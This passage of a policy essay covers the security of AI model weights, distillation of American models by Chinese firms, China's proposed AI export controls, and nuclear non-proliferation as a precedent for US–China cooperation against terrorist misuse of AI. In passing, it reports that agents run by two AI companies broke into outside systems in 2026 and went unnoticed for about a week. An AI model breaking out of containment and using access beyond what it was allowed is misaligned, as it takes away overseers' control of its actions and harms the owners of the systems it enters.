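On these figures, good security is most valuable during the adaptation buffer, while a capability is new, and much less valuable once others can afford to reproduce it. For a thief with a little over $1 million, stealing a model protected to SL3 might be far cheaper than spending $100 million to train one. But if training costs fall threefold a year, training an equivalent model will cost less than $1 million after a little over four years. If they fall sixfold a year, that will take about two and a half years. After that, stealing the model would save little.

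The size of the file gives defenders an advantage. A thief could copy the 671 gigabytes of DeepSeek's R1 in an hour and a half over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the developer limited data leaving its secure network to one megabyte per second, copying would take almost eight days, which gives security staff a reasonable chance to notice. Anthropic adopted such limits in May 2025, along with a rule that a second person must approve some actions.

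Anthropic designed those measures to stop most criminal groups and other non-state attackers, but did not claim they would stop the most sophisticated states. When RAND wrote its report, it did not think SL5 was possible yet, and it expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it. No leading developer appears to have claimed since then that it could keep out a determined great power.

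Outsiders mostly have to rely on the companies' own claims about their security. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in 2026 were failures to contain software rather than to prevent theft, but a company that does not notice for a week what its agents are doing might also be slow to notice an intruder. SL3 may be enough to keep models from extremist groups, provided the states that can defeat it do not publish or pass on what they steal.

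### Distillation

Distillation lets a rival copy some of a model's abilities from its answers, without access to its weights. Companies routinely do this with their own models to produce smaller, cheaper versions. American AI companies object when competitors distil their models without permission.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with the model. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee that month. Anthropic argued that models copied this way are unlikely to keep the safeguards of the originals, so dangerous abilities could spread without them.

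Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, was among the critics. He pointed out that Anthropic had itself trained on other people's work without permission. The company had agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books. His point is a fair response to Anthropic's complaint about its property, but it does not affect the argument about safety.

Distillation may explain only part of the Chinese companies' success. Anthropic attributes about 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, less than 1 per cent, which seems very little for a company that trains models on trillions of words. Chinese developers also have skilled researchers, and Interconnects notes that they release their models sooner. Anthropic's figures come from its own investigation, and the company has a commercial interest in tighter controls on its Chinese competitors.

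Distillation may work poorly for the abilities that matter most here. The Decoder's headline suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind American models at developing exploits. A plausible reason is that Claude and its competitors refuse many advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on their answers would have few good examples to learn from. If so, the safeguards on closed models make these skills harder to copy as well as harder to misuse directly. This explanation is a guess, and a developer can train hacking skills in other ways once its model is good at programming.

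If a Chinese company collects 16 million answers from a closed American model, trains its own model on them and publishes the weights, anyone can use the abilities it copied. A group like Boko Haram is very unlikely to carry out this distillation itself, but it could use the published model. Banning the group's own accounts on the American model would not prevent this.

### China's Announcement 48

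The best open models now come mainly from China, so American rules on weights can limit them only a little, and Chinese rules could do much more. On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and its Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026). It proposes adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of technologies that Chinese companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Twenty-three of them concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power.

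MOFCOM wants to ban exports of 14 of the technologies and require licences for the other 26. Six of the bans and 17 of the licence requirements would apply to AI technologies, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that the bans would cover AI that generates and alters malicious code, if it meets certain technical thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Exporting AI that helps find software flaws would require a licence.

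A ministry spokesperson said that such technologies could threaten both national security and "the shared security of humanity" if non-state actors or malicious entities acquired them, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. This concern resembles that of Hendrycks and colleagues about terrorist groups.

ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, explains that large models have their own entry, under which companies would need a licence to export the weights and other core technology of any model that used at least 10²⁶ calculations in training, has at least two trillion parameters, or has "global leading" capability. A model can qualify as "global leading" by ranking in the world's top ten on just one of several measures.

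No Chinese model released by 20 October was thought to have met the first test. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, a fifth of the threshold. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had more than two trillion parameters. Chinese developers are short of chips, and many build very large models that use only a small part of the network for each request, so the number of calculations understates how capable their models are. The parameter test covers more of these models, although a developer could avoid it by staying just under two trillion.

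China's Ministry of Commerce says it does not intend its proposed export controls on AI to end the open release of the country's best models, though as written they might have that effect. Technology that is already public through open release or academic papers would fall outside the controls. New open releases would get automatic licences, so a company could go ahead almost as soon as it had reported the release, according to ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), which reprints the ministry's answers to reporters. Offering a restricted model to foreigners through an app or website would not count as exporting it.

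A foreign extremist could therefore still use a restricted Chinese model online, or download one after its developer had registered it. ChinaTalk thinks the controls on frontier models are mainly meant to protect Chinese companies' intellectual property. The exemptions fit that reading because they exempt users who do not threaten a company's business, even if those users are dangerous.

The ban on malicious code could matter more if it applied to a general-purpose model that happens to be good at hacking. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies to look at a system's technical performance, actual functions and intended purpose. A tool built to attack power stations would presumably fall under the ban. It is much less clear whether GLM-5.3 would. If its skill at finding flaws put it in the restricted category, it is also unclear whether the automatic licence for open release would cover it.

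The announcement's registration requirement took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies have to register before exporting any of the listed technologies, and they also have to register exports that have already begun. The requirement applies when they transfer ownership abroad, license a technology for use abroad or come under foreign control, and MOFCOM can add further cases. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that required registration while the ministry was still collecting comments.

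Registration does not seem to have delayed open releases for long. On 22 October, six days after the announcement, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and had completed their open releases and overseas licensing, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. However, state media had an interest in showing that the system worked smoothly, and two large companies may have had an easier time than a small one would.

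The comment period ended on 15 November. Two days later, Jincheng Tongda & Neal warned companies that the easier terms for open release were still proposals, but the duty to register was already binding. Akin wrote on 20 November that the technologies the rules would cover and the activities companies had to register were both unsettled. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still describes the changes as proposed, and no final catalogue appears to have come out by then.

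Because public technology is exempt, a company that expects its next model to pass two trillion parameters can avoid the licence by publishing the weights before the rule is final. ChinaTalk pointed out this incentive to publish early, but it is hard to tell whether any company has acted on it. If some have, the proposal may have briefly sped up the spread of models it was meant to control.

If the Chinese government adopts the rules, it will know about each major open release in advance and can block it by withholding a licence. It could use that power to give defenders everywhere another six months or a year before a model as good at hacking as Mythos becomes free to download. The promise of automatic licences suggests that it does not currently plan to do this. Chinese companies would also be reluctant to lose the foreign users they have gained through open models unless their American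 competitors accepted a comparable limit.

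## Rivals cooperating to keep weapons from third parties: the nuclear rules and the US–China talks on AI

A limit on open-weight models, like much of what Hendrycks and colleagues propose, would work only if both the United States and China enforced it. Rival great powers have cooperated to restrict weapons before. In August 1967, while American troops were fighting a Soviet-armed enemy in Vietnam, the United States and the Soviet Union put forward identical drafts of a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

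### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the members that already have nuclear weapons promise to negotiate towards disarmament. About 190 states have joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

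Even without trusting each other, the superpowers had reasons to keep nuclear weapons from other countries. Moscow was especially afraid of a West German bomb, and Washington worried that a smaller ally with its own bomb could drag it into a war. In 1977 Soviet officials warned Washington that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. American intelligence confirmed this, Western governments put pressure on South Africa, and the test did not take place. South Africa went on to build six bombs in secret, but later dismantled them.

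The treaty left suppliers a lot of freedom. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the next year to agree on conditions for nuclear exports. These meetings led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members, including China. Its guidelines are not legally binding, and its members have not always applied them evenly. In 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India from its main condition for nuclear trade, although India had never joined the treaty.

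After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure its former rival's weapons. Congress began funding this work in 1991 at the urging of Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Over the next two decades, the Nunn–Lugar programme helped deactivate more than 7,600 nuclear warheads and destroy about 900 intercontinental missiles. In 1994 an American team flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly two dozen bombs, out of a poorly guarded plant in Kazakhstan. But Russia let the main agreement lapse in 2013 and ended most of the remaining joint security work soon afterwards, as relations with Washington worsened.

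The NPT mainly binds states. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, deals with terrorists and other non-state actors. It orders all states to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to these actors (Pan and Cheng, 2025, *Unleashing AI for Peace*). It applies even to countries outside the NPT, but it sets no penalties and lets each government decide which laws are appropriate.

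### Forecasts and failures

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the possibility that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only ten countries have built them, and nine have them now. Four of the ten (India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea) built theirs after the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited Soviet weapons and gave them up.

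This is far better than Kennedy feared, but it does not show how much the treaty achieved. His figure was a warning rather than a careful forecast, and many countries had other reasons not to build a bomb. South Korea and Taiwan abandoned secret programmes largely because the United States, which protected them, insisted on it. The treaty probably made that pressure easier to apply, because the two countries had signed it.

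The worst known failure involved Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. While working at a Dutch company in the 1970s, he took designs for uranium centrifuges and used them to help Pakistan build a bomb. From the late 1980s he and a network of private suppliers sold the technology to other countries. Iran bought centrifuge designs and parts. North Korea received about two dozen centrifuges, according to Pervez Musharraf, who was Pakistan's president when the network was exposed. Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges and received a bomb design.

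Khan's network made parts in Malaysia and shipped them through Dubai, much as chip smugglers now use front companies in Southeast Asia. In October 2003 American and British intelligence agencies tracked a ship carrying thousands of parts to Libya and arranged for it to stop in Italy. Libya gave up its programme two months later. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Musharraf pardoned him almost immediately.

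Great powers may all want fewer nuclear states and still make exceptions for their partners. The bomb design found in Libya was Chinese, and China had reportedly given it to Pakistan in the early 1980s. The United States knew about Pakistan's bomb programme but kept sending aid in the 1980s because Pakistan was helping Afghan fighters against the Soviet army. It cut off most of that aid in 1990, after the Soviet withdrawal.

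### A rule of date

The NPT counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, whether or not its government is rational, responsible or accountable. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China qualify. China first tested a device a little over two years before the cutoff, not long after Kennedy had considered attacking its nuclear sites. India first tested one seven years after the cutoff.

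Indian politicians have called the treaty "nuclear apartheid". They object that it asks most countries to give up for ever a weapon that five others may keep only because they got it first. The five have not fully kept their commitment to pursue disarmament. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but all five are modernising their weapons.

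Defenders of the treaty reply that countries without nuclear weapons benefit from it too, because it keeps their neighbours from getting them. Most of its members evidently accept this, since they agreed in 1995 to extend it indefinitely. The treaty's test for which countries may keep nuclear weapons is also easy to check, because it depends on whether they had tested one by a set date. If the test had been whether a government was responsible, Washington and Moscow would have spent years arguing over whether China passed, and probably over whether the other did. Protecting countries from nuclear-armed neighbours was a good reason to stop the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968, but it is a much less convincing reason for five countries to keep theirs permanently.

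A similar rule for AI might recognise countries whose companies had trained a frontier model by the end of 2026, which would mainly mean the United States and China. It would be clear but hard to enforce for long, because other countries could reproduce the same capabilities more cheaply each year. It would also be harder to justify than the nuclear rule, because a country can have a modern economy without nuclear weapons but might fall behind in medicine, science and industry if it gave up advanced AI.

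### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

According to *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), one encouraging similarity is that building a bomb and training an advanced AI model both require inputs that few countries can produce: enriched uranium or plutonium for the bomb, and advanced chips for the model. The United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power, so an agreement between them would cover most of it.

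The computing power needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, as Toner argues, while the amount of nuclear material needed for a bomb is fairly stable. The IAEA's rough measure of what a country would need to make one is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched uranium.

AI models are also easier to copy than the equipment needed to make a nuclear weapon. Klyman and Piliero note that a country cannot easily hide the transfer of reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists, whereas little can be done once a developer has openly released a model. Khan's network sold both equipment and bomb designs. Investigators later found digital copies of bomb designs on the computers of some of its Swiss members and could not rule out that others existed. But Libya still needed thousands of working centrifuges before it could use its design, and the parts for them had to travel by ship. Someone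 who copies a finished AI model needs only enough chips to run it.

Civilian use is also easier to separate from military use in the nuclear case. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, and Klyman and Piliero say the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries that aim to prevent proliferation in this way. The same AI model, however, might help a chemist develop a drug and a terrorist make a nerve agent. The contrast is less sharp than they suggest, because India's "peaceful" reactor produced plutonium for a test, and a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. But inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, while no comparable measurement separates a harmless AI model from a dangerous one.

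Private companies do most AI development. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments built two. A treaty between governments would therefore have to reach companies through national law, as Resolution 1540 does with private traders in weapons technology. Pan and Cheng want governments to confirm that the resolution already requires them to reduce the risk of AI helping non-state actors obtain weapons of mass destruction. Such a confirmation would be much quicker than negotiating a new treaty, although it would not cover an AI-assisted cyberattack on a power grid.

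Pan and Cheng also propose taxing AI products according to how much each could contribute to such weapons, with credits for companies that help prevent the weapons from spreading. This would give developers a reason to add safeguards before release. But the tax would require a reliable way to measure the danger, which Pan and Cheng admit is difficult, and would be hard to collect on a model that people can download for free.

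Breaches would also be harder to detect. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, observes that chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research that take up much physical space. About half of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to reliably find every cluster of that size. Inspectors looking for a terrorist group with a copied model would have the same problem.

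Scher lists 28 methods that might help, including interviews with researchers, rewards for whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows its members to demand such inspections at any site in another member country, but none has done so. Several of the methods rely on someone inside a project or on knowing whom to watch, so they are more promising against a large company than against a group of six working from a flat.

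AI is in one respect easier to monitor than nuclear material, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can read what users ask, as Anthropic did with the weapons cell in Yemen. But each company sees only its own customers' requests, so a group that uses both American and Chinese models is easier to detect if the two sides share what they find.

Because AI is so hard to contain, Klyman and Piliero would rather have governments agree on how to behave. One precedent they cite is a 1972 agreement in which the American and Soviet navies promised to avoid dangerous manoeuvres near each other's ships. Another is the 2015 promise by Presidents Obama and Xi not to hack companies for their trade secrets, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. Promises between governments also do not restrain terrorist groups.

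The sharing of safety technology is a more useful precedent. According to Klyman and Piliero, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the coded locks that prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. Each superpower was safer if a thief or a rebellious officer could not fire the other's missiles. By the same logic, an American company might teach a Chinese competitor how to protect its model weights from criminals, although better security would also make it harder for American intelligence to sabotage the competitor's project.

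### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The American and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese contributor to the Brookings collection that includes Chan's essay, says the meeting produced nothing substantial. He blames differing ideas of the threat, differing policies and the change of government in Washington. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, an agreement Zheng calls largely symbolic.

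The talks resumed in September 2026, when American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Days later, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue, a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and another exchange in November. Their announcements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House calls AI "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it.

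The announcements left difficult questions open. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked how the agreement defined an incident and who would answer at each end. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the November talks should define a major risk and settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what would happen if it did not. OpenAI could not have met a strict reporting deadline after the break-in at Hugging Face, because it did not yet know that it was responsible.

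Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, which says Xi called for more coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It does not mention terrorists' use of AI.

The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a more specific result the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had explained how anyone would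 monitor compliance. The agreement might make an accidental war less likely, but it would not keep AI from third parties.

United Daily News's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the two governments had also scheduled the promised exchange on AI for 27 November. Bessent had said he expected it to cover how to test advanced models before release. No English-language account seems to have appeared by early December, so it is unclear whether the exchange took place or what it achieved.

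### What the Brookings essays propose

The Brookings essays came out of unofficial talks that the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held since 2019. The essays deal directly with AI misuse by terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors. Chan proposes common safeguards for AI models, shared information about people who try to misuse them, and a hotline.

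Common safeguards would stop attackers from choosing the laxer country's models. Suppose, with invented figures, that a dangerous request gets past an American model 5 per cent of the time and past a Chinese one 40 per cent. Someone who tries both has a 43 per cent chance of success (1 − 0.95 × 0.6), if the two results are independent. Halving the American model's failure rate would reduce this to about 42 per cent, while halving the Chinese model's would reduce it to 24 per cent. If the American model were the laxer one, China would have more to gain than the United States from the other's improvement. Common safeguards would help much less with open-weight models.

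Chan suggests that the United States and China exchange examples of malicious requests, patterns of behaviour and the possible identities of those involved. The two governments have cooperated a little on terrorism and cybercrime. But a request that got past Claude's safeguards would also interest Chinese military hackers, so Anthropic might not want to send it to Beijing. The governments also disagree about who counts as a terrorist. In 2020 the United States removed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, which China blames for attacks in Xinjiang, from one of its terrorism lists. An American company could reasonably fear that China would use shared names to pursue dissidents.

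A narrower exchange would avoid part of this problem. The United States and China have both accepted UN sanctions on Boko Haram, which has reportedly used American models as well as China's DeepSeek. If companies in one country banned a Boko Haram account, they could warn companies in the other without the two sides having to agree on a general definition of terrorism.

The hotline is meant for cases where a third party makes an attack look as if it came from the other country. It could help prevent a catalytic war, but only if officials answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Chan recommends regular exchanges between crises, which might make officials more willing to answer.

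The other contributors are broadly sympathetic but stress different limits. Michael O'Hanlon points out that laboratories and computers are much harder to monitor than nuclear facilities, and that governments have never managed to create a verification system for the treaty banning biological weapons. He doubts that shared standards will be enough while the great powers use advanced technology against one another. Qi Haotian would start with small, specific steps, such as parallel safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. He also wants any rules to leave poorer countries free to use AI for their development.

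Zheng thinks cooperation between the two countries is necessary but not enough, because attackers could move to a third country with weaker rules. He would extend their agreements through the United Nations. Like Qi, he opposes broad denial of technology, but he wants to keep the most dangerous capabilities and the "enabling inputs" from non-state actors. Those inputs presumably include chips.

### The same chips

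China has little reason to help enforce American chip controls while it is their main target. If a dealer in Shenzhen wanted to sell a few Nvidia servers to North Korea, Chinese customs officers would be in the best position to stop him. But if the servers had been smuggled into China, reporting him could expose how Chinese companies get their own chips. A shared register of chips would have the same drawback for Beijing.

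Washington announced its latest restrictions, on renting chips abroad to Chinese companies, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent leads the American side of the AI dialogue, and his department helped write the rule. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures.

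American officials could reply that they did both things during the Cold War. From about 1950, the United States and its allies restricted exports of computers and other advanced technology to the Soviet bloc through a committee known as CoCom. Washington and Moscow still worked together in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The precedent is encouraging, but the Soviet Union had its own nuclear industry and joined the group as a supplier. It did not have to help Washington enforce CoCom's rules against itself. In AI, the United States wants to keep the same chips from China as from terrorists and North Korea.

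This might change if China became a major exporter of AI chips. It would then have to decide which customers to trust, and might want other suppliers to follow similar rules so that it did not lose sales. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", and American policy aims to keep them behind.

The politics are difficult even without the chip dispute. Bessent says American laboratories must keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models, and VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, and Trump's party lost control of Congress in November. Chan told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

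He himself proposes much less than a treaty. The two countries could agree on safeguards against biological misuse, or warn each other about Boko Haram's accounts, without changing who may buy H200 chips. They could also agree before they knew how to verify compliance, because each would benefit from its own safeguards even if the other cheated. Controls on chips and open-weight models would be harder to agree on, since a country that complied could lose customers or fall behind a rival that did not.
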